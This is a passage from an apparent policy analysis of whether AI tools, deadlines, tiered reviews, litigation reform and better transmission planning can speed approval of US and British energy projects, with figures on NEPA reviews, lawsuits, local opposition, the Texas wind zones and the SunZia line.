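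The risk depends on how agencies use the tools. An agency could have one AI draft the text and another compare every number with its source, then spend the time saved on a second human check. The final statement might then contain fewer errors than statements do now. But an agency that replaces half its reviewers with the drafting tool will probably get more errors.

### Nuclear licenses and British planning offices

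Two of the four reviews in the CommentNEPA test were for nuclear licenses. The software found 57% of the staff's categories for a nuclear fuel factory in South Carolina and 42% for the Comanche Peak power plant in Texas. The difference may be because the factory's review had half as many categories to choose from. Both results are too weak for a regulator to rely on without checking.

Public comments are a small part of nuclear licensing, though. Developers mainly have to show that the reactor is safe, which takes thousands of pages of engineering analysis. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft began working on AI that assembles engineering and safety reports for license applications. This could save developers a lot of labor, but the labor saved doesn't show how much sooner a regulator would issue the license.

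Deadlines may save more time than AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The license for the Vogtle reactors took four years, so a similar project would save two and a half years if the commission met the limit. If AI then halved the remaining time, it would save another nine months.

Trials at three English councils measured time savings more clearly, but for a much smaller task: turning old planning maps and documents into digital data. The British government's AI tool, Extract, took about three minutes per record, compared with the one to two hours staff usually need, a reduction of at least 95%.

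Digital maps help developers find sites without hidden restrictions, and they spare planners some tedious searching. But a lack of digital maps rarely delays a wind farm. The largest energy projects in England go through a national process in which inspectors have up to six months to examine the application and three more to write a report, and a minister then has up to three months to decide. AI could help the inspectors finish early, although objectors would still need time to make their case.

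### Deadlines, page limits and fees

Reformers have tried for decades to speed up NEPA reviews without AI. According to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), virtually every administration since Carter's has tried and mostly failed, partly because agencies fear lawsuits. That may be a little harsh, since the median EIS took a year less in 2024 than in 2010–2018.

Congress set the current deadlines and page limits in June 2023. It is too early to judge the deadlines. Agencies finished 41% of the 2024 statements within two years, the same share as in 2022, but they had started many of those reviews before the law passed. A deadline can also encourage an agency to delay a review's official start instead of working faster.

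Page limits have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that the median energy EIS fell from 260 pages to 212, not counting appendices, and that 35% still exceed even the 300-page limit for the most complex projects. The main text may have become shorter partly because authors moved material into the appendices. AI could make this worse by making long documents easier to write. The experts found Claude Code's drafts the best in the test, but often too wordy.

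Since July 2025, agencies have also had to finish an EIS within a year, or an assessment within 180 days, if the developer pays 125% of the review's expected cost, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026). The extra cost is small compared with the roughly $200,000 per megawatt that delays cost wind and solar developers in the Berkeley survey.

But a fee can't speed up bird surveys that have to wait for the nesting season. In the geothermal example, ten months of surveys would leave two months of a one-year review for everything else. A developer who wants the one-year review will need to finish most of the fieldwork before applying. That saves time overall only if the developer would have been waiting for something else anyway, such as the grid study.

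### Reusing earlier reviews

An agency can also study a whole region or type of project once, in a programmatic review, and then write a shorter "tiered" review for each project. For example, the federal solar plan in the CommentNEPA test covers 11 western states and identifies land with fewer conflicts, so the agency doesn't have to start from scratch whenever someone proposes a solar farm there.

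Zapatka and Landau found that a tiered EIS took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one. The 16-month difference is about eight times the estimated saving from AI in the geothermal example. The programmatic review takes a median of 914 days, so the time saved on two tiered projects would roughly offset it. The samples are small, though, and agencies may use tiering mostly for easier projects, so other factors probably explain some of the difference.

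Only 12% of the assessments and impact statements for clean-energy technologies were programmatic or tiered. AI could make tiering easier by finding every earlier study of the same area and checking which conclusions still hold. Testers of PermitAI's search tool reported that it made their research about 50% more efficient. A search that lets the agency rely on an existing study could save far more time than a tool that helps write a new one.

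AI could also help a project qualify for a lower level of review. Suppose a developer uses it to redesign a power line to avoid a wetland and two archaeological sites. If the remaining effects aren't significant, the agency can write an assessment instead of an EIS. The median for clean-energy assessments is 10 to 14 months, depending on which of Zapatka and Landau's figures one uses, compared with 33 for an EIS, so the developer could save well over a year.

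Agencies can make this easier by expanding the list of exclusions. According to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), they have adopted 195 since January 2025, including one for advanced nuclear reactors that the Department of Energy has already used five times. The permitting bill in the Senate would add more exclusions and make deadlines enforceable, according to Bookbinder's critical memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). But an agency may exclude a project that needs a study and discover the problem only after construction has begun.

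Coordination between offices can also save time. Salmon live in both rivers and the sea, so two agencies often have to review a project that affects them. Herrgott told Soraghan that having both agencies do their reviews at the same time saved one project eight months. AI could easily spot such overlaps, but the agencies would still have to agree to work in parallel.

### From months to weeks?

OpenAI expects the average approval time for federally reviewed infrastructure projects to fall "from months to weeks". Whether that is realistic depends a lot on which reviews the average includes. Most energy-related reviews are categorical exclusions, which already take days or weeks, while a typical environmental impact statement takes more than two years. AI could bring some simple assessments down to weeks where the data already exist. It couldn't do the same for a large project that needs new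 surveys, formal consultation and public comment unless the agency also dropped or shortened those steps.

For some projects, the Interior Department's emergency procedures allow it to complete an environmental impact statement in about 28 days, and in May 2025 it completed a environmental assessment in 14 days. Agencies have also been skipping public comment, which the text of NEPA doesn't specifically require. Environmental groups have sued over nine mining, oil and gas projects that the department reviewed without public comment.

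Boling thinks agencies that don't consult the public may not learn about a problem until they are in court. If he is right, some of the time saved at the start will be lost later. The emergency procedures also do less for decarbonization than you would expect from their speed, because they leave out wind and solar and cover fossil fuels as well as geothermal, hydropower and uranium.

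## Can better planning reduce lawsuits and local opposition?

Federal agencies win most lawsuits over their environmental reviews, but even a suit that fails typically takes a year and a half. AI could help agencies win more often, though this would save little time. Local opposition is harder to reduce, because many objectors understand the project and still don't want it. AI can help developers work out better offers and find places where fewer people would object. It also helps opponents, who can now buy a set of AI-written objections to a British planning application for £45.

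### How often do opponents sue?

In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) looked for lawsuits against 355 projects that finished an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. They found suits against 28% of them, and 89% of the sued projects faced a claim that the agency had violated NEPA.

| Type of project | Number in the study | Share with a lawsuit | Average length of review |
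|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipelines | 18 | 56% | 2.1 years |
| Wind farms | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |

The solar figure comes from only 14 lawsuits in almost nine years, so it may be less alarming than it looks. The few solar farms that need an impact statement tend to be huge or in sensitive places. The study leaves out the typical solar farm on private land, where a neighbor who sues will usually challenge the county's permit instead.

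Other researchers have concluded that NEPA lawsuits are rare. Ruple and Race, whose work Bennon and Wilson review, estimated that opponents challenge about one decision in 450. Both findings can be true because Ruple and Race counted every decision, including a great many minor ones that agencies exclude from detailed review. The 31% figure is more useful for someone planning a large power line.

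Developers were also more likely to cancel projects that had faced a lawsuit. The lawsuits may not have caused the cancellations, because opponents probably sue most often over projects already in trouble.

*The Procedural Hangover* covers the largest set of court cases, more than 1,400. It comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to make permitting easier. The median project spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. For energy projects, a median of three years passed between the agency's final approval and the final ruling. Developers can often keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge orders a halt, so not all of this time is delay. But a bank may not want to lend hundreds of millions of dollars to a project that could lose its permit.

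### Writing for the judge

Only 26% of the rulings in the Breakthrough Institute's data found a legal flaw that the agency had to fix, yet agencies write as if they expect to lose. According to *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025), the average impact statement has grown from around 400 pages in the late 1970s to around 1,700, including appendices. Liscow, a law professor at Yale, cites an estimate by a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency that about 90% of the detail is included to reduce the risk of losing in court. This estimate is one lawyer's guess, but it is consistent with the growth in length.

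The extra writing probably delays the average project more than it helps. Suppose there is a 28% chance of a lawsuit, a 26% chance that the agency then loses, and a loss delays the project by two years. The expected delay is 1.7 months. If extra detail halved the chance of losing, it would save less than a month on average, so spending three months on it would make projects slower overall. But officials have a reason to add the detail anyway, because they have to explain a loss in court but not three months of careful writing.

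Agencies may also win so many lawsuits because their reviews are so detailed, so cutting the detail could make them lose more often. Bennon and Wilson think the right balance between speed and detail depends on whose money is at risk. Private energy developers pay for every month of delay, so they push for a quick review and accept a higher risk of a lawsuit. Highway departments spend public money and can keep revising.

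### What the Supreme Court changed

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to be more lenient toward federal agencies' environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the environmental review for paying too little attention to the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should generally accept an agency's reasonable decisions about how much a review should cover.

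Agencies won 71% of NEPA appeals outright in 2025, according to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*. They won about 92% of the appeals decided after the Supreme Court's ruling that year, which implies that they won less than 60% of those decided before it.

Some of this jump may be luck. Only about a dozen rulings followed the decision, and about a third of them involved the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which won all its cases that year. Agencies had also done unusually badly before the decision, compared with the roughly 80% of appeals they won between 2013 and 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. Danko and colleagues list ten gas cases in 2025 and none about wind or solar, so among energy projects, the decision has mainly helped gas pipelines so far.

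The decision could save more time outside court than in it. If agencies trust it, they can leave out much of the detail they include to guard against lawsuits, and opponents who expect to lose may not sue. But officials who have spent their careers preparing for lawsuits may take years to change how they write.

### Would AI-checked reviews lose less often?

In one case that Danko and colleagues describe, the Forest Service acknowledged other herds near a grazing area but didn't analyze the combined effects on them. In another, it left a neighboring forest project out of its analysis. The Bureau of Land Management lost on one point because it hadn't explained why its final plan departed from a standard it had used to compare the options. An AI system that checked each section of a review against the others would have a good chance of finding gaps like these.

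However, even lawsuits that fail take a long time. Liscow reports a median of 18 months for suits that fail and 30 months for those that succeed on at least one point, before any appeal. If 26% succeed, the average is about 21 months (treating the medians as averages). If AI halved that share, the average would fall by only about a month and a half.

An agency that loses a lawsuit also has to fix its review. In a California forestry case that the Breakthrough Institute describes, 13 months passed before the Forest Service had supplied the missing information and the court had lifted its ban. Avoiding half of such fixes would save nearly two more months per lawsuit, bringing the total to a little over three months per project challenged in court. Averaged over all large projects, the saving is about one month each.

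Opponents can run the same checks. The agency has an advantage because it can fix flaws before publishing the review, but AI may lead to more lawsuits if it makes them cheaper to prepare. By the same calculation, the whole saving would disappear if the share of large projects facing a suit rose from 28% to about 32%.

People are using AI in court. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) reports that a British barrister had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of AI-invented citations in courts and tribunals by June 2026. These cases cover many areas of law and include only litigants whose careless use of AI was detected.

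### How common is local opposition?

State and local governments had adopted at least 888 restrictions on renewable energy projects by the end of 2025, according to *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation*, from the Sabin Center at Columbia Law School. The center had counted 237 in May 2023, according to MIT's *Mapping Resistance* (2023), but part of the increase comes from the center's researchers getting better at finding old restrictions. Nearly all of the 888 are local, and half apply only to wind.

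Some restrictions are outright bans, while others require such large distances from homes and property lines that nothing fits. These restrictions reduce construction less than their number suggests. The World Resources Institute's *Clean Energy's Growing Problem* cites a study of six Great Lakes states in which local laws reduced large-scale solar development by 18%, or about 8 GW, by 2040. That is a serious loss, but developers can still build most of the solar in other places.

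*Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States* (Webb and Norman, 2026) also counts 567 projects that had met significant local opposition. Developers have canceled about 40% of them, though not always because of the opposition.

Those counts don't show what share of all projects face opposition. Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, searched almost 36,000 news articles for protests, lawsuits, hostile legislation and critical letters. They found opposition to 17% of 1,184 American wind projects between 2000 and 2016, and to 18% of 231 Canadian ones. The American share rose from 13% in the first half of the period to 19% in the second.

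A study of 686 large solar farms that opened in 2022 and 2023 found little or no conflict at 56% of them and a high level of conflict at 19%, according to UMass Amherst (2026).

Both studies probably understate the problem, because they mostly cover projects that developers finished or nearly finished. The solar study includes only farms that opened, so it omits any that opponents stopped. The safest conclusion is that most projects that get built face fairly little opposition, which is consistent with developers' view that opposition is a leading cause of cancellations.

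The number of opponents is often small. When articles about American wind protests mentioned attendance, the median was 23 people. Larger projects and those in areas with a higher proportion of White residents attracted more opposition. The Republican share of the vote made no clear difference. In the solar study, race and wealth didn't consistently predict conflict, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on wind farms will work for solar.

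### What lowers opposition?

Location makes some difference. Stokes and colleagues cite a study of 69 Midwestern wind projects that found less opposition where farming was more commercial and the landscape was less scenic. Their own data also show less opposition to projects with community ownership, where local people usually share the profits. Based on their averages, about 12% of those projects met opposition, compared with 18% of the others. This may be partly because communities that already like wind power are more willing to invest in it.

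Payments are promising but poorly tested. Michigan offers local governments $2,500 to $5,000 for each megawatt of wind, solar or storage they host, or up to $1 million for a 200-megawatt solar farm. Based on the Berkeley survey, a delay would cost that farm's developer about $40 million. If a payment made such a delay ten percentage points less likely, it would be worth up to $4 million to the developer, so there may be room for much larger payments. But WRI considers Michigan's incentives too new to have had an observable effect.

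Who gets the money also matters. The wind and solar industry pays landowners about $1.4 billion a year in rent, but a neighbor who looks at the turbines from across the road may get nothing.

People tolerate a project better when they think the process was fair, and nearly everyone recommends talking to them early. But a developer usually has to secure the land first, in private negotiations, so many of the decisions have been made by the time the neighbors hear about the project. Early talks can also give opponents more time to organize, as one developer in the Berkeley survey found.

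States can also take the decision away from local governments. The solar study found less conflict where a state agency issued the permit, although its lead author, Juniper Katz, warns that this doesn't prove state permitting is better. Developers in Michigan can choose between state and local approval, and Illinois leaves the decision with counties but limits how strict their rules can be, according to UMass Amherst. The Sabin Center sees signs that the pace of new restrictions is slowing in states with such laws.

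But overruling local people can shift their opposition elsewhere, such as to the courts. Ontario removed local governments' power to block wind farms, and 37% of the projects there met opposition, the highest rate that Stokes and colleagues report for Canada. In October 2026, an English county council went to the High Court to challenge a solar park that the national government had approved (Eichler 2026, *Council launches High Court challenge over solar park*).

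*Go slow to go fast?* (2025), a research review from Berkeley Lab, finds that differences in permitting rules explain relatively little of how solar projects fare, except for rules written to stop them. Most problems arise when opponents use the permitting process to turn their objections into legal action. A state that simplifies its forms without changing opponents' minds may therefore see little improvement.

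### Which objections can information answer?

Communities resist energy projects either because they expect harm or because they no longer trust the decision-makers, according to *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026). Better information helps with some objections based on expected harm, but with very few based on distrust. The table sorts some common objections by what might settle them.

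| Objection | What might settle it | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| "The panels will poison the soil" | Test results from similar panels | A clear answer with sources |
| "The turbines will keep me awake" | A noise forecast and a limit the developer must obey | A forecast for each house |
| "My house will lose value" | A price guarantee or payment | An estimate of the likely loss |
| "I'll lose my view" | A different layout, or compensation | Thousands of alternative layouts |
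| "Farmland shouldn't become a power plant" | Possibly nothing | A map of other sites |
| "Nobody asked us" | A real chance to change the plan | Little, unless the developer is willing to change it |

The first objection is mostly about facts, and a good answer could change some minds. The Sabin Center has published rebuttals of 38 false claims about clean energy, though it accepts that some criticisms of projects are valid. But correct information can backfire. Stokes and colleagues cite experiments in which information about wind power's effects strengthened opposition among people who already believed it was harmful.

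In the middle rows, the resident may be completely right. A turbine can make noise and spoil a view, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. The developer has to reduce the harm or compensate residents for it. AI can lower the cost by testing more layouts and offers than a human team would have time for, but somebody still has to pay.

The farmland objection is a conflict of values. If a resident wants the valley to stay as it is, a chatbot can't resolve the objection by correcting factual errors. AI may be most useful for finding a site in a different valley, although this won't help with a transmission line that has to cross the original one.

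### AI for residents who want a deal

AI could also help people reach agreement. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a system that reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement that as many members as possible can accept. British participants tended to prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. But the participants were discussing general political questions. A resident who expects to live next to a turbine for 30 years has more at stake, and may have good reason to hold out for a better offer.

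A county could use a similar system before a developer chooses a site. It could ask a few hundred residents which areas, distances and payments they would accept, show them the consequences for tax revenue and bills, and publish what most of them support. Officials would then have better guidance than they get from a hearing attended by a small group of angry people, and developers would know which areas to avoid. The main risk is that residents suspect the county or developer of steering the result, especially if outsiders cannot inspect the software.

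### AI for residents who don't

The British service [Objector] shows how cheap opposition has become.

Objector charges £45 to scan a planning application, rank the possible grounds for objection and produce letters, speeches and videos for the planning committee. The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* reports that a rival, PlanningObjection.com, sells AI-written letters for £99. Objector's co-founder says it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant, which is fair, since developers have always had professional help and now have AI too.

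Councils struggle with the volume of objections. Duck quotes the head of a land development company, who has an interest in the matter, as saying that a single scheme can now attract thousands of long objections built on similar templates. Most of the complaints so far are about housing, but smaller solar farms go through the same councils. Some AI-written objections also cite court cases and appeal decisions that don't exist, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025). A planning officer has to check these before dismissing them.

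English councils are testing a Google tool that helps process applications, and software like the kind American agencies use to sort comments could group similar letters. With these tools, councils may be able to handle the extra reading. The political effect is harder to manage, because elected councillors notice how many people object.

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted seven to five against phasing out gas-powered appliances, after the agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. The Los Angeles Times later found that the comments came through CiviClick, an AI-powered campaigning platform. When agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California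 Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026).

Nobody knows whether the comments changed the result, but two members changing their votes would have reversed it. The campaign needed a list of names and an agency that treated the number of emails as a measure of public opinion, but it didn't need particularly good AI. Now that writing a letter takes almost no effort, officials who want to know what residents think will have to verify who is writing or commission a proper poll.

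### An industry with plenty of money and AI

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data center side lost 40. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Across all the measures, 77% of voters voted against data centers, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

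Money and access to AI were not enough for the data center industry to win over local voters. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that political groups aligned with the industry spent millions of dollars on the elections and achieved little. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials elsewhere will weigh that risk to their own jobs even when a developer shows them a favorable economic forecast.

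The votes are weaker evidence about solar and wind farms. Voters worried about electricity costs as well as land use and local control, and solar farms, unlike data centers, supply power. More than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions, so measures were probably more common where residents were already angry. Much of the industry's spending went to candidates rather than to these local votes. Nobody has published a test of whether AI-designed payments or layouts would have changed the results.

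Still, in an exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. A wind developer facing a vocal minority can benefit from showing officials what everyone else thinks. But an accurate poll about a data center would only confirm that most residents oppose it, so the developer would have to offer the town something it wants.

### Fewer lawsuits in return for an earlier say

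Liscow proposes keeping NEPA but changing it through what he calls a "green bargain". Congress would make it harder to stop a project in court after the review, and in return agencies would do more to involve the public before the review.

His proposals for the courts include:

- Judges would overlook an error in a review unless fixing it could have changed the decision, which is similar to the rule in Germany.
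- Opponents would have less time to sue. An earlier Senate proposal set the limit at 150 days.
- Cases would start in an appeals court, skipping the district court.
- Judges would need stronger reasons to halt construction during a lawsuit.
- If a majority of each party in a state's legislature approved a project, nobody could sue over its NEPA review.

In return, agencies would hire more staff and seek out people who don't normally come to meetings, including those who would benefit from the project. They could use citizen assemblies, in which a representative group of residents studies the question and makes a recommendation. They could also pay communities to accept a project. At present, paying one group often achieves little because another group can still sue. Liscow would therefore make some agreements binding on everyone affected, though he admits that deciding who negotiates would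 be hard.

The main objection is that courts protect people with little power. An agency can listen to a poor neighborhood and then ignore it, but it has to obey a court order. Mahoney describes Black-led groups in Memphis that have challenged pollution from an AI data center, as part of a much older demand for a say in what gets built near their homes. Liscow accepts that excessive reform could weaken an important check on government. His bargain is also lopsided in one respect, because opponents would give up rights that courts can enforce in exchange for a duty to consult them that courts couldn't enforce. He makes that duty unenforceable so that it doesn't become another reason to sue.

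Past lawsuits only partly support this objection. Fewer than 6% of the rulings in the Breakthrough Institute's larger study dealt with environmental justice, which concerns the unequal burden of pollution on poor and minority communities. Environmental nonprofits took part in 75% of the judgments. Liscow's own research found that after NEPA passed, highways became more expensive in richer areas but not in poorer ones. However, rulings don't capture the whole effect of a right to sue, because an agency that fears a lawsuit may move a highway away from a poor district before anyone sues.

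The proposals also carry very different risks. Starting in an appeals court would shorten lawsuits without preventing anyone from suing. A 150-day limit would change little in the typical case, since opponents usually sue within six months, but it would spare developers and banks years of uncertainty about late challenges. Letting a legislature rule out lawsuits is riskier, because a poor neighborhood can easily be outvoted there, even when a bill has support from both parties. Congress could adopt the first two proposals and gain some of the speed without asking anyone to give up the right to sue. The Senate's permitting bill includes its own limits on lawsuits.

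AI is better suited to the consultation half of the bargain. It could put a 1,700-page review into plain language, answer residents' questions at any hour and show how a different route would affect each street. That would make it cheaper to involve people while the plan can still change. But the agency would have to publish its options before choosing one, which many agencies now avoid because each rejected option gives opponents something to argue about in court.

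## Can major power lines be planned, approved and paid for sooner?

Texas planned and built about 3,600 miles of high-voltage line between 2005 and early 2014 to bring wind power to its cities. SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, took about twice as long. Both needed a lot of engineering analysis, but Texas was faster mainly because one state commission could choose the lines, approve them and charge every customer for them. Better analysis can still help elsewhere by finding designs that more states will accept and ways to send more power through existing wires.

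### How planners choose a shared line

Planners start by forecasting where people will use electricity and which power plants will supply it. They have to look far ahead because a large line may not open for a decade. Order 1920, a FERC rule from May 2024, requires a 20-year plan with at least three scenarios, made at least once every five years (*2025 Transmission Planning and Development Report Card*, Zimmerman, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). A group that campaigns for more transmission published the report card. Even five-year forecasts can be badly wrong. Between 2022 and 2025, the predicted five-year growth in peak US demand rose more than sixfold, largely because of data centers and new factories.

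Engineers then propose lines and simulate the grid with and without each one. Order 1920 lists seven benefits they must estimate, including cheaper generation, less power lost in transmission and protection against extreme weather. Large lines often do well in these estimates. A 765-kilovolt line delivers each unit of power for about 75% less than a 230-kilovolt line, but it is usually worth building only if planners add up the needs of many places over many years.

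Regulators also have to divide the cost among groups of customers, roughly in proportion to the benefits each group receives. The company then still needs the state approvals and the land.

AI could do much of the forecasting and simulation, but these take a small part of the total time. MISO typically expects a regional line to open 6 to 10 years after approving it. It has approved two large groups of lines in about five years, so planning each group took very roughly two and a half years. Halving the planning time would save about 15 months of the total 8.5 to 12.5 years, or 10–15%.

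MISO chooses the builders of some regional lines through competitive bidding, which takes 8 to 20 months. In April 2026 a group of utilities asked FERC to let MISO suspend or bypass the bidding for some projects, arguing that it delays them by 16 to 20 months. The utilities have an interest in this change because they would get some of the lines without competing for them.

MISO replied that its records show no difference in timing between lines it put out to bid and lines it assigned directly. That is weak evidence, because only one of the bid lines has opened (six months early). MISO also sets the opening dates before it knows which lines will go out to bid. If both kinds of line meet those dates, the schedules may include spare time, and a company that gets a line without bidding could finish sooner than planned.

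Lines between regions are harder still. Zimmerman and colleagues explain that each region often has to find that it needs the line and approve it before the two regions evaluate it again together. The regions use different forecasts and count benefits differently, so a line can pass one test and fail another. AI could run thousands of designs through both regions' models to look for one that passes both. That would be a real improvement, but no federal rule requires the regions to look for such lines.

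### Plenty of construction, few large lines

US companies built, upgraded or rebuilt 85,000 circuit-miles of power lines between 2016 and 2024, according to a draft of the Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026). A circuit-mile is a mile of one circuit, so a mile of towers carrying two circuits counts as two. Only 4% of the total was at 500 kilovolts or above. Lines between regions made up about 150 of the average 9,400 circuit-miles a year.

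Utilities built most of these lines to keep the local grid reliable, replace old equipment or serve growing demand. Less than 1% of the mileage was built mainly to relieve congestion, which happens when a full line keeps cheap power from reaching customers. Yet congestion cost $11 billion in 2023. Local utilities built 98% of the mileage, and they have little reason to propose a line that mainly helps customers elsewhere.

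Companies completed 888 miles of new transmission lines at 345 kilovolts or above in 2024, down from nearly 4,000 in 2013, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025). A Department of Energy study estimated that about 5,000 miles a year are needed, according to pv magazine's *Transmission build last year was at one fifth the pace needed* (2025).

Figures for a single year can be misleading because one long line can make up much of the total. Utility Dive reports that companies installed only 1.8 miles of 500-kilovolt line in the first eleven months of 2025, down from 554 miles a year earlier. The 2025 figure evidently leaves out the SunZia line, which was energized that year according to WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in the West. FERC's *State of the Markets 2025* (2026) counts more than 7,000 circuit-miles of new and upgraded lines in 2025, mostly lower-voltage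 lines of around 138 kilovolts.

### Texas builds lines before the wind farms

Texas has its best wind in the west and most of its customers in the east. In the early 2000s, developers didn't want to build wind farms without transmission lines, and utilities couldn't justify building the lines before the wind farms existed. In 2005 the state legislature told the Public Utility Commission of Texas to designate "competitive renewable energy zones" and arrange for lines to serve them.

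The commission settled on five zones in 2008. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had studied several possible networks, and the commission picked one that could carry about 18.5 GW of wind power. It assigned the lines to companies in 2009, and they finished the last ones around the start of 2014. The network cost about $7 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $5 billion. In 2009, ERCOT had to turn away about 17% of potential wind output because the lines were full, but that share had fallen below 1% by 2014.

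ERCOT's analysis helped by showing the commission what each network would cost and how much wind power it could carry. The law also let the commission commit to lines before anyone had built the wind farms. The commission didn't have to prove again that each line was needed, so hearings could focus on the route. Every customer on the ERCOT grid helped pay for the lines, so no city could hold up the plan by disputing its share.

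ERCOT's grid also lies entirely within Texas, so no neighboring state could refuse permission. Most of the land was private, so little federal review was needed. Landowners fought some of the routes, especially in the scenic Hill Country, but a commission had the power to decide where the lines would go.

Americans for Clean Energy Grid's *Fewer New Miles* (2025) cites the 2013 national peak in line construction as evidence that the country can build quickly with the right policies. Much of that peak came from the Texas program, so it is mainly evidence about one state with unusual powers. Good planning doesn't seem to explain Texas's pace. Zimmerman and colleagues give the state a C for regional planning and a D- overall, but it built about 2,400 circuit-miles a year between 2016 and 2024, more than any other region.

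### SunZia's long wait after approval

SunZia's developers proposed the line in 2006 (OK Energy Today, *SunZia starts supplying power*, 2026). The Bureau of Land Management approved a route across federal land in January 2015 and signed the right-of-way agreement in September 2016. Construction began in 2023. *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* (Groom, 2026) reports that the line and its 3,650-megawatt wind farm, which together cost $11 billion, were fully operational in June 2026.

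Eight years passed between the project's first federal approval and the start of construction. Using AI to write the original environmental review faster would not have shortened this period, which began after that review was finished. New Mexico's utility regulator turned the project down in 2018, and the developers later moved part of the route because of a missile range and a wildlife refuge, which required another federal review. Better route planning might have avoided some of this delay, but only if the planners had known early on what the military and the state would accept.

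Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico told Reuters that the government should be able to reach the right answer in five or six years instead of 17. Development began in 2008, according to Groom. With six years for approvals and three for construction, SunZia would have opened in about 2017, nine years sooner. That may be too optimistic, since the developers would also have needed buyers for that much wind power in 2014, when demand was lower.

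SunZia avoided the argument over cost allocation. Millar's *New SunZia transmission line is a plus for reliability and affordability* describes a subscriber model, in which the developer recovers the cost without the charge that all customers of the California grid operator pay. This works for a line that mostly serves one huge wind farm. The model is much harder to use for a line with hundreds of small beneficiaries, because each can hope that the others will pay.

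Planning a large corridor at the start has helped somewhat, because the original permits covered two lines. The second is now a separate project called RioSol, which WECC expects to be operating before spring 2029.

### A two-state line that fails

Suppose a $1 billion line would carry wind power from a state called West to a state called East. Over the life of the line, East's customers would save $2 billion. West's customers would pay $300 million more for power, because cheap electricity that used to be stuck in West could now go to East. West's landowners and local governments would receive $100 million in rent and taxes. For simplicity, assume the wind farms' owners break even.

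| Arrangement | East | West | Both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states split the cost equally | +$1,500 million | –$700 million | +$800 million |
| East pays the whole cost | +$1,000 million | –$200 million | +$800 million |
| East also pays West $300 million | +$700 million | +$100 million | +$800 million |
| East pays for the line and a $150 million substation in West | +$850 million | +$100 million | +$950 million |

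The line is worth building in every row, but West would reject it in the first two. Dividing the cost in proportion to the benefits doesn't solve the problem, because West would pay nothing for the line but still lose $200 million, for which the rule provides no compensation.

In 2007 Arizona's utility regulator rejected a power line to California, partly because it expected the line to raise power prices in Arizona.

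Any payment from East between $200 million and $1 billion would leave both states better off. However, West can't rely on a promise, because once the line is built, a later government in East could stop paying and West couldn't easily withdraw its permission. West needs the money in advance, or a contract that a court or federal regulator will enforce. The two states could also spend years haggling over how to split the $800 million.

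A better computer model would help with some of this. Suppose existing studies estimate that the line would leave West anywhere from $500 million worse off to $100 million better off. If a better model estimates a loss of $200 million, East knows roughly how much compensation to offer. But if West's officials had expected to break even, that estimate could lead them to reject a line they would otherwise have approved.

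The model would be most useful for changing the line itself. The last row of the table assumes that AI finds a place for a substation where West's customers can also draw on the line. The substation adds $150 million in costs and $300 million in benefits. It is still a transfer, since East pays for it, but East can't easily take it back. Some lines, such as long direct-current ones, don't have this option because they need a very expensive converter station wherever power gets on or off.

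Congress could also take away West's veto. FERC can approve the route of an interstate gas pipeline even if a state objects, but it can't do this for most power lines. The Senate's permitting bill, BAAJA, would also change some rules for power lines.

### More power through the same wires

A quicker option is to use existing lines more fully. Current heats a wire, which makes it stretch and sag towards the ground, so operators limit how much power each line can carry. They have traditionally set the limit for a hot day with little wind and kept it for a whole season. FERC concluded in 2021 that these worst-case assumptions leave capacity unused.

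"Ambient-adjusted" ratings change the limit every hour with the air temperature, which typically adds 5–15%, according to *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings* (Tsuchida, 2026). "Dynamic" ratings also account for the cooling effect of wind, often using sensors on the line, and can add 10–40% or more. They suit wind power well because the wires tend to be coolest when nearby wind farms are producing the most.

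Great River Energy, a utility in Minnesota, measured the change on one of its lines from July 2024 to July 2025, compared with its old seasonal limits:

| Season | Adjusted for temperature | Adjusted for temperature and wind |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | +20.1% | +50.5% |
| Winter | –8.8% | +22.5% |

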